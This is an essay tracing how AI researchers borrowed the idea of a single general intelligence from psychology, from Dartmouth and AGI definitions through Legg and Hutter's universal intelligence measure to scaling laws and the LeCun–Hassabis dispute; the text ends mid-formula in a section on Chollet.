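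This conjecture treats each feature of intelligence separately, so it could be true even if intelligence consisted of a thousand unrelated skills, as long as someone could describe each of them. The proposal's seven topics included programming a computer to use language, arranging artificial neurons so that they form concepts, measuring how hard a calculation is, and adding some randomness to make programs more creative. The four proposers came closest to describing a general quality when they wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself.

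McCarthy later gave one reason for the name in a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted to avoid the word "cybernetics", the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Using it would have meant either accepting the field's leading figure, Norbert Wiener, "as a guru" or arguing with him.

Critics give a second reason for the name. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says it was a marketing term from the start, grouping diverse problems under a label that would appeal to a funding agency. Sinha also attributes the name to the search for money and a distinct brand, and argues that it has led people to judge computers against human minds ever since. The proposers wanted money, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave them $7,500, so some salesmanship is likely. But McCarthy's testimony supports the cybernetics motive, while the case for marketing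 rests mostly on the document being a grant application. McCarthy suggested that historians could look for the foundation's internal memoranda, which might show what it thought it was funding.

The name "artificial intelligence" didn't come from Spearman. McCarthy insisted that AI began as a branch of computer science and that its founders treated human behavior only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks. He made an exception for Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied people. But they wanted to know how a person solves a problem, whereas intelligence testers had mainly studied why some people score higher than others.

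The new field also had a narrower idea of thinking than some earlier enthusiasts. Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, had argued in *Giant Brains* (1949) that any machine that handles information and flexibly controls its own sequence of operations can think. His readers could build one from relays and two light bulbs. The historian Thomas Haigh describes AI as a retreat from this position in *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM. Simon believed that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it processed a payroll. AI researchers worked on tasks that people did well and computers did badly, and a task tended to leave the field once ordinary programs could do it. Because the field's boundary moved as programming improved, it couldn't mark off a fixed quality.

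### General problem solvers and intelligence tests

Newell and Simon relied more heavily on the idea that intelligence is a single quality. Their first program, the Logic Theorist, treated proving a theorem as a search through a branching tree of possible steps, and used rules of thumb to ignore unpromising branches. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If most thinking works this way, a program that does it well should be able to move from logic to puzzles to everyday problems. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the techniques worked startlingly well on textbook theorems but disappointed elsewhere. Later programs for chess and theorem proving were far stronger, but they used specialized methods that didn't resemble human thought.

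In a lecture published in 1976, Newell and Simon proposed that a "physical symbol system" has the necessary and sufficient means for "general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that stores patterns standing for things, combines them into expressions and follows rules to produce new expressions. They used "general intelligent action" to mean behavior with the same scope as human behavior, suited to the system's goals and surroundings.

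Newell and Simon's hypothesis is a strong form of the claim that people and machines share intelligence, because it implies that both work in the same basic way. But they also wrote that there is no "intelligence principle", just as there is no vital principle that makes things alive. They compared their hypothesis to the biological doctrine that all living things consist of cells. That doctrine identifies what living things have in common but doesn't rank them by how alive they are.

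Other AI researchers were less interested in a common mechanism. Minsky defined AI in 1968 as the science of getting machines to do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, and in *The Society of Mind* (1986) he described the mind as a large collection of simple parts. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet contrasts Minsky's view with one he traces to Turing, that intelligence is a general ability to learn new skills. He relates the two views to crystallized and fluid intelligence, the two parts into which Cattell split the general factor. According to Chollet, Minsky's view was so dominant that AI textbooks often didn't mention learning until the mid-1980s.

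Minsky's definition can mislead, because a skill that is evidence of intelligence in a person may not be evidence of it in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been able to learn, and could probably have learned other things instead. Chollet points out that this inference fails for a chess program, because its programmers may have done the learning. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) suggests that it was the team behind IBM's Deep Blue, with the help of a powerful computer, that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He also observes that AI researchers have mostly measured how well machines perform particular tasks, and have seldom tried to measure their intelligence.

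There were exceptions that clearly borrowed from psychology. In the early 1960s Thomas Evans, a student of Minsky's, wrote a program to answer intelligence-test questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five?" It worked from descriptions of line drawings. It first found rules that would turn A into B, such as removing the inner shape, and then chose the answer that let it keep as much of those rules as possible when starting from C. The program could answer only this kind of question, on which it did about as well as a high school student.

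In a 1973 paper, Newell complained that psychologists were explaining one experiment at a time and that their explanations never added up to a theory of the mind. One remedy he proposed was to write a single program that could take a whole intelligence test, such as the Stanford–Binet. He cared less about the program's IQ than about forcing researchers to explain many abilities with one design.

In 2003, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski started a research program based on test-taking, which they called psychometric AI. They defined an agent as intelligent if and only if it does extremely well on every accepted and validated test of human intelligence. They later added tests of creativity and mechanical ability. Legg and Hutter replied that such tests assume the test-taker isn't simply a collection of special routines for answering IQ questions, which is a safe assumption about a child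 but not about a computer.

That same year, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe presented a program of less than a thousand lines that scored above 100 on several published IQ tests by recognizing common types of question. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the quality it is said to measure. These results suggest that a test can have good construct validity for people and almost none for programs. Adding more tests helps, but Legg and Hutter noted that someone then has to decide which ones to add.

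Hernández-Orallo tried to avoid that choice with his C-Test, which uses puzzles like those in IQ tests but calculates their difficulty from the length and running time of the programs needed to produce each pattern. Legg and Hutter connect this approach with psychologists who believe in g and describe intelligence as "the ability to deal with complexity", which is a closer link to Spearman than anything at Dartmouth.

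### Chess before walking

By then AI's results had become hard to place on a single scale of intelligence. In 1961 James Slagle's program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology solved 84 of 86 calculus problems, many of them from the institute's final exams. In 1979 a wheeled robot at Stanford, which Hans Moravec had equipped to navigate by television camera, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

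Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people do it rather badly.

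Recognizing a chair in a cluttered room is harder to dismiss as merely physical than walking, which one could argue isn't a form of intelligence. Turing separated people's physical capacities from their intellectual ones for that reason. He thought it as unfair to penalize a machine for losing a beauty contest as to penalize a man for losing a race against an airplane.

Intelligence tests are a misleading guide to what is difficult, because their designers chose questions that some people answer and others don't. Nearly every adult can recognize a chair, so a psychologist would learn almost nothing about differences between adults by asking them to do it. The general factor therefore leaves out whatever everyone can do. A machine's score on the same questions is weak evidence of whether it has the abilities that testers could take for granted in people.

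Moravec later pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills and social interaction among the peaks, and computing power as a flood slowly covering it. This picture represents machines with a single quantity, the water level. It gives human abilities many separate heights, which is close to the ability-profile view.

### Where "AGI" came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He was worried about an arms race, so the term was tied to the claim about power from the beginning. His definition describes a range of uses and doesn't require a single quality underlying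 them.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes Ben Goertzel's account of how the term caught on. In 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at and beyond the human level, and they couldn't think of a title. Goertzel emailed colleagues for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". A conference series spread the name, and Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

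Goertzel contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", which does specific things in specific settings. He wanted systems that could adapt when their goals or circumstances changed and carry knowledge from one context to another. The "general" in AGI began as the opposite of "narrow", and he doesn't refer to Spearman's general factor in his account of the title. The similar wording is weak evidence that one phrase came from the other.

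Legg turned to psychologists for definitions. With Marcus Hutter he published *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), whose sources include Gottfredson's statement, *The Bell Curve* and Boring's 1923 article. They condensed some seventy definitions into one sentence, which describes intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and wrote a formula that would give any agent a single score. They borrowed the psychologists' wording, but they had no evidence like Spearman's correlations for machines, and their definition didn't depend on any.

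Later definitions of AGI varied. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind founder, proposed asking a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that an AGI should be able to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that each definition involves a judgment about which abilities are worth having. Suleyman's test, for example, leaves out caring for a sick relative.

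They identify a smaller group of researchers who import g directly and apply factor analysis to machines' results. Others try to define AGI without assuming any underlying quality. In 2023, for example, Legg and his colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. This gives each system a position on a grid, which is harder to mistake for an amount of a single quality.

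### One ladder for all minds

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, described the picture now used most often in arguments about superintelligence. He wrote that most people imagine a scale of intelligence with a "village idiot" at one end and Albert Einstein at the other. If the scale began with mice and chimpanzees and continued past humans, those two would be "nearly indistinguishable points". Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, drew a similar scale in *Superintelligence* (2014) to suggest that AI might pass quickly through the whole human range. The mathematician I. J. Good had raised that possibility in 1965.

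The picture resembles Spencer's continuous scale of minds from 1855. Yudkowsky denied that it was IQ with the ends extended, though it is easy to read that way. He described g as a statistical abstraction from differences between humans, and compared it to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". He was interested in the difference between species, which he attributed to a design that all healthy human brains share. Like the critics of IQ, he held that a factor drawn from human differences can't be extended to other kinds of mind.

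Yudkowsky's version still needs a unit, because saying that Einstein is much closer to the village idiot than to a chimpanzee compares the sizes of gaps, and a ranking doesn't give those. His spacing on the ladder is an informed guess, as Galton's was. Comparing what each species has achieved, such as building rockets, gives the individual human brain credit for thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. No chimpanzee has built a rocket, but no one person has built one from scratch either.

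Bostrom was more careful than the drawing suggests. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, he denied that superintelligence requires "general" intelligence, and left open what structure of abilities might let a machine match or outdo people. He also wrote that we would have no idea what an AI could do even if we knew it had an IQ of 6,455. He preferred to ask about particular abilities, such as hacking, strategy and persuasion. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes further and rejects the idea of a single ladder of intelligence, but keeps the idea of general intelligence in the sense of an ability to achieve many goals in many environments.

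### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

The most direct borrowing came in March 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. *Sparks* takes its definition of intelligence from the statement Gottfredson wrote in 1994, citing the 1997 reprint. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience.

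Bubeck's team set GPT-4 tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields. They worried that the model might have seen standard benchmarks during training, so they invented many tasks of their own and described their approach as closer to traditional psychology than to machine learning. They asked it to prove, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They had it draw a unicorn by writing code for a diagram, then removed the horn from the code and asked the model to put it back, which it did in the right place.

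GPT-4 did well across most of this, and the team concluded that one could reasonably regard it as an early and incomplete AGI. They also reported failures. Given 9 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 72, the model couldn't find the one number to change to make the total 99. (Changing the 4 to a 7 works.) The team attributed such errors to weak planning, and noted that the model couldn't keep learning from experience after its training ended. Planning and learning from experience were both on Gottfredson's list.

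Many readers objected to the source of the definition. Bjarnason (2023), in *Linda Gottfredson*, drew attention to it that April by linking to a profile of her by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organization critical of her work on race. Live Science's *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst* describes the statement as a defense of *The Bell Curve*, and reports that a later version of the Microsoft paper dropped the citation without adding any reference to psychology or cognitive neuroscience in its place. The later version kept part of the definition, listing reasoning, planning and learning from experience, but without the citation, its debt to psychology was harder for readers to see.

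Gottfredson's views on race have no bearing on what GPT-4 could do. A better objection is that she and her co-signers were describing people, whose scores on different tests are known to correlate. Bubeck and his colleagues tested one model on a list of abilities and found it good at most and poor at some. This is evidence that the model had broader abilities than narrow AI. Testing a single model couldn't show whether those abilities came from one quality, because correlations require a group of test-takers.

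Others complained that outsiders couldn't repeat the experiments, since Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 that was never released to the public and OpenAI hadn't said what was in the model's training data. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *The New York Times* that the paper was an example of big companies using the research format for public relations. Krakauer observes that responses to the paper divided much as psychologists had in their long argument over g.

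Researchers have continued to borrow from psychology since then, with more care about what they borrow. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from the hierarchy that Cattell and Carroll helped to develop. It scores the broad abilities in the middle of that hierarchy and adds up the scores, so a machine could get full marks whether or not anything like g connects its skills.

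## The case that people and machines share one quality

The best arguments for the single-quality view don't depend on g. IQ compares a person with other people, so it can't directly compare a person with a machine. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute measure that could score a fly, a chess program or a person without relying on the scores of others. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

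### A score for any agent

An agent can be anything that receives signals and chooses actions, including a person pressing keys. The environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing how many heads will come up. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will detect the bias and change its guess.

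An agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

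The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Legg and Hutter chose it to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because its rule is simpler.

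Suppose only two environments existed, with complexities of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.25 and 0.125. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.5 and 0.9.

A: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.25

B: 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.2375

A comes out slightly ahead, although B earns more in total, because A does better in the simpler environment.

Deep Blue, the chess computer, would get a very low score because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue would earn little reward in any other. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a crude program that only records which action has earned the most reward after each observation. They were less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses, and they thought some learning programs might score about as well as people.

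The measure also gives very little weight to complex environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that don't. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, hardly enough to state the rules of chess.

Of the four claims, the formula mainly supports quantity, because it gives every agent a number on one scale. It supports sharing in a limited sense, since it applies to people and machines regardless of what they are made of. It does not support unity, because a single score can combine unrelated abilities. A decathlon score, for example, adds up the results of ten events, and officials could calculate it even if sprinting ability had nothing to do with throwing the javelin. No one can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.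 Legg and Hutter presented the formula as a definition and left building a practical test for later.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on its language, which theorists specify by choosing a reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the programs. They often ignore the choice because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using an interpreter, a translation program of fixed length. Switching machines therefore changes K by no more than the interpreter's length. A few extra bits hardly matter when comparing long programs, but K is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a 20-bit interpreter could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

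Changing each environment's complexity by one bit is enough to change the result for A and B. If another reference machine swaps the two complexities, the first environment has a complexity of 3 and the second of 2. A's score then falls to 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1625, while B's rises to 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.2875. B is now well ahead, although neither agent has changed.

Hutter co-wrote both the definition and the most damaging account of this problem. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) considered an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing. They showed that a legitimate set of weights can give this environment 99.9% of the total. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move.

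Leike and Hutter also built weights that favor any chosen routine. These weights emphasize an environment that cuts off all reward as soon as the agent departs from the routine, so even an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. The same method works against AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to earn the highest possible score. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, favors the simple ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It can score close to the minimum if its designer and its examiner use different reference machines. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

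These reference machines can be criticized as contrived, and Leike and Hutter agreed that their own examples were unnatural. Legg and Hutter had admitted in 2007 that a new machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. However, nobody has managed to say which machine is natural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that no stable weighting exists. Averaging over all the machines doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to choose the weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that this kind of averaging leads back to the same class of predictors as choosing a single machine.

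People could agree to use the same reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests this for the related problem of predicting sequences, where the choice matters little as long as everyone makes the same one. The meter is also a convention, and that doesn't make length subjective. But switching reference machines can change which of two agents is more intelligent, while switching from meters to feet never changes which of two people is taller.

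Another approach is to require properties that any sensible measure should have. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, study measures that treat reward and punishment symmetrically. Rewiring an agent to respond to each reward as if it were a punishment, and vice versa, should flip the sign of its score. An agent that does nothing ignores both, so the rewiring doesn't change its behavior and its score has to be zero. This condition rules out the machines on which an agent that does nothing scores close to the top, though it leaves many others.

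A commenter in *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposes using experience instead to correct an agent's bad starting assumptions. A predictor observes what happens next even when its prediction was wrong, so evidence gradually corrects such assumptions. An agent observes only the results of its own actions, so if it starts out assuming that leaving its routine would be disastrous, it may never leave and never learn otherwise. The commenter would have an operator force the agent to try other actions during a long learning phase. This might well correct the agent's assumption, but whoever scores the agent afterwards would still have to choose the weights.

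The most useful reply is that the weights matter only when each agent does better than the other in some environments. An agent that earned 0.95 in both of the example's environments would beat A and B on any reference machine. No agent can outscore another in every computable environment, because for every agent there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish everything else. But few of those environments interest people.

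*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, takes roughly this position. It treats intelligence as a continuum but describes its use of Legg and Hutter's 2007 score as "not literal". It defines superintelligence as superhuman ability across virtually all tasks of human interest. Such a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem. It would rank above people under almost any reasonable weighting. If a model beats people at some tasks and loses at others, the ranking depends on the weights, as it does with A and B.

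### One kind of model, many kinds of work

When Legg and Hutter wrote their definition of intelligence, broad ability in machines was mostly a hope. For decades, each achievement in AI had tended to come from its own program. They observed that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

Large language models have changed that. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of an error. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, which is a remarkable rate for research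 problems.

Genewein and colleagues put these manuscripts alongside very different work in software. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a project of about 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. OpenAI's models have found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that could give users more control over a computer than they should have, and have drafted repairs.

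These results come from several systems, and an engineer supervised the Bun project. But all the systems are large networks trained in the same two stages, text prediction and reinforcement learning. If mathematics and software engineering were unrelated abilities, one might expect each to need its own kind of machine, as chess once did. Someone who holds the single-quality view would say the simplest explanation is that both kinds of work use one general ability.

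There is also a theoretical reason to expect a shared quality. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes how a model trained to predict sequences from many different tasks can get the lowest possible loss only by working out the task from the start of each sequence and adjusting its predictions. If the tasks include every computable one, with more weight on simpler ones, the ideal result is the universal predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It can learn any computable pattern, with total error limited by the pattern's complexity. Adding a planner to this predictor gives AIXI. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on internet text approximates the same ideal as far as computing power allows.

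This is probably the best argument for unity, because it identifies a single procedure, predicting and then planning, that could underlie success at every task. However, it describes an ideal that no computer can reach and that real models only approximate. Li and Teng proved that a predictor can come very close to this ideal overall and still fail badly at particular tasks. If it falls short by η, the extra error averaged over all tasks is about η, but the extra error on a single task of complexity K can be as large as about η × 2^K. Leaving aside constant factors, if η is 0.001 and K is 20, the average is 0.001 and the worst case is about 1,000. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models do so well on benchmarks and so poorly on some unusual tasks. Even if the universal predictor is the right way to think about these models, a real model need not have a single level of ability.

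Breadth alone is weaker evidence for unity than it looks, because a large enough network could learn a separate set of skills from each kind of text. It would help to know whether training a model on one subject improves its work in another, and whether models that are better at one thing tend to be better at the rest. Factor analyses of benchmark scores examine the second question. The breadth of these models does establish generality, in the sense AI researchers use the word. It also supports the weak form of sharing, since machines now succeed at work that people regarded as clear evidence of intelligence in other people.

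### Intelligence as the logarithm of resources

In February 2025 Altman published a short post, *Three Observations*, on the economics of AI. He wrote that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he meant mainly data and the computing power used to train and run the model. On this view, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Altman said that the gains are continuous and predictable, and that the scaling laws predicting them hold over many orders of magnitude.

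A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They usually measure loss, and have repeatedly found that it falls roughly as a power of computing power:

loss = a × (computing power)^(−b)

where a and b are constants that they estimate from the data. Suppose that b is 0.05 and that a model starts with a loss of 3. Each tenfold increase in computing power then cuts the loss by about 11%. Perplexity, the number that OpenAI now compares to IQ, follows from the loss.

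| Computing power | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 10× | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 100× | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 8.4 |

Altman's formula is correct here if "intelligence" means the negative logarithm of the loss, which rises by the same amount at every step. It is incorrect if intelligence means low perplexity, because the improvements shrink from 5.6 to 3.7 to 2.5, or if it means 1 divided by the loss, because the improvements grow. All three definitions rank the four models in the same order and fit the measurements equally well. The experiments therefore establish the order, but the equal steps come from the choice of definition, as they did when Galton divided men into evenly spaced grades.

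This choice affects forecasts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power is growing about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient methods, which makes 11.25, and round down. If Altman's formula is right, AI gains the same amount of intelligence every year. If capabilities instead grow in proportion to effective computing power, they grow tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues say either could be true, or anything in between. They call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones sometimes break down. Capabilities also depend on the mix of resources. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022, outperformed larger models because its developers had trained it on more data for its size.

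Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that Altman's phrase "linearly increasing intelligence" is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of intelligence. He draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller ones. Michell thought scientists must establish this separately before trusting an instrument that produces numbers. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, equal steps can represent unequal differences in hardness. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

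Altman's defenders could point to the history of temperature. People used thermometers for about two centuries before Lord Kelvin defined a scale whose equal steps didn't depend on how mercury or any other substance expands. The early thermometers were still useful, and they helped physicists develop the theory that later justified the scale. Loss and composite scores may help researchers develop a theory of intelligence in the same way. Until there is such a theory, the comparison with temperature can't justify saying that one model is twice as far ahead as another.

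Another of Altman's three observations is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. One can check this without a unit of intelligence, by picking a benchmark score and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Genewein and colleagues cite studies that put the annual fall at a factor of five to thirteen.

The evidence on resources therefore supports ranking similarly built models by intelligence, which is the weak form of quantity. It doesn't cover people, because the curves don't include human brains. Altman's remaining observation in *Three Observations* is that the social and economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially. This is closer to the claim about power, but he offered no measurements to support it. He also expected AI software engineers to be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others", and a single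 number would hide that unevenness.

### Success at reaching goals

The view is easier to defend without any claim about how minds work. McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. On this definition, a person and a language model can both be intelligent without sharing any mechanism. Biologists use "fitness" in much the same way, and can call both an oak and a hare fit even though the two work differently.

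Legg and Hutter accept the awkward consequences of this position. Critics bring up the enormous look-up table, or a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding a word. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how a system works inside if it succeeds across a huge range of problems. If understanding improves performance, their measure already includes its effect, and if it doesn't, they consider it irrelevant to their purpose. Efficiency doesn't affect their measure either. In their view, a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would be as intelligent as the person, but not more intelligent because its brain is smaller.

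In this modest version, intelligence need not be one quality. People and machines share only the results they can achieve. That is enough for many practical purposes. An employer who wants a contract translated, or a security agency worried about break-ins, mainly needs to know whether a system will succeed.

Someone has to decide which goals count, even in a definition presented as a neutral common language. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's 2023 grid leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. Physical tasks are no harder to test than mental ones, and including them would make current AI look much less general. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid such judgments by including every computable goal and weighting each by program length, but program length depends on the reference machine, which someone has to choose.

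In Legg and Hutter's formula, each environment fixes which actions are available to the agent. A high score means that an agent would make good use of whatever opportunities it had, even if it had few. The claim about power is therefore not true by definition, although the definition does count a system as more intelligent if it succeeds more often.

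## The case that no such quality exists

People who reject the single-quality view usually make one or more of three arguments. Some say that human intelligence is a set of specialties that only looks general. Others say that good performance isn't the same as intelligence, or that intelligence doesn't come in amounts. Still others object to the history of the idea and the interests it serves. Articles often combine these arguments, but each could be right even if the others were wrong, and some could be right even if a single quality exists.

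### Is human intelligence specialized?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he objected that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialized. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. His main example was chess, which he said people play badly because they don't have enough memory to search widely through the tree of possible moves. He also cited Moravec's paradox, noting that robots still can't do what any cat can.

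Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from, but said the design of a general system, "in the Turing Machine sense", can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He found it amazing that people had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

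LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems. He also calculated that human brains can perform only a vanishingly small share of possible visual tasks. If the optic nerve carries a million signals, each either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns of signals. A visual task, such as deciding whether a scene contains a cat, sorts every pattern into yes or no, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. If a brain has 10^14 connections between its cells, and each takes 32 bits to describe, there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains, far fewer than the number of tasks.

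The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those tasks sort the patterns at random, with no rule shorter than a complete list of the answers, and nobody wants to perform them. Being unable to do them doesn't make a system narrow, just as lacking almost every possible string of letters doesn't make the Library of Congress a narrow collection.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has the opposite fault, because its standard is too easy to meet. A simple program that tries every possible rule, starting with the shortest, could also learn any computable pattern in principle, but it might take far too long. How much a system can learn in the time it has matters more. His remark about chess and the 747 is better evidence of that, because people learn a great many things that can't have helped their ancestors to survive.

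### No free lunch

Hassabis was referring to the no-free-lunch theorem when he conceded that finite systems must specialize. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved another for search methods in 1997. According to the learning version, if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do only as well as guessing, on average, on cases they haven't seen.

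Suppose a forecaster sees three days of weather, each sunny or rainy, and predicts the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day sequences. Each three-day beginning can continue in two ways, and any forecasting rule gets exactly one of them right. The rule "tomorrow will be like today" is therefore right in 8 of the 16 sequences, and so is "tomorrow will be different". If all 16 are equally likely, the first three days give no information about the fourth, and greater intelligence would not improve the forecast.

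Real weather has regularities. Suppose each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before. Four sunny days in a row then have a probability of 0.256, compared with 0.004 for sun, rain, sun, rain. The first rule is right 80% of the time and the second 20%. The theorem is still true, but its assumption that all sequences are equally likely no longer holds.

The theorem rules out a learner that is best in every imaginable world, but leaves open whether one learner could do well across most of what happens in this world. The world might contain a few kinds of regularity that one method can exploit, or many kinds that each need their own method. This is a question for experiment. A single type of neural network can now do a wide range of work, which makes the first possibility more plausible than it was ten years ago.

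LeCun's argument also has less to do with the single-quality view than it seems to, because a quality can be specialized and still be single. Human eyes respond only to a narrow band of wavelengths, but opticians can still measure how sharp a person's vision is. In the same podcast, LeCun said that intelligence comes down to predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which sounds very much like one quality. If he is right that human intelligence is specialized, then "general" is a bad name for it and matching people is an odd definition of generality, but intelligence could still be one quality.

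### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, objects to judging intelligence by performance. In his 2019 paper Chollet argued that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like for a system, either by building in knowledge or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, its intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

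difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

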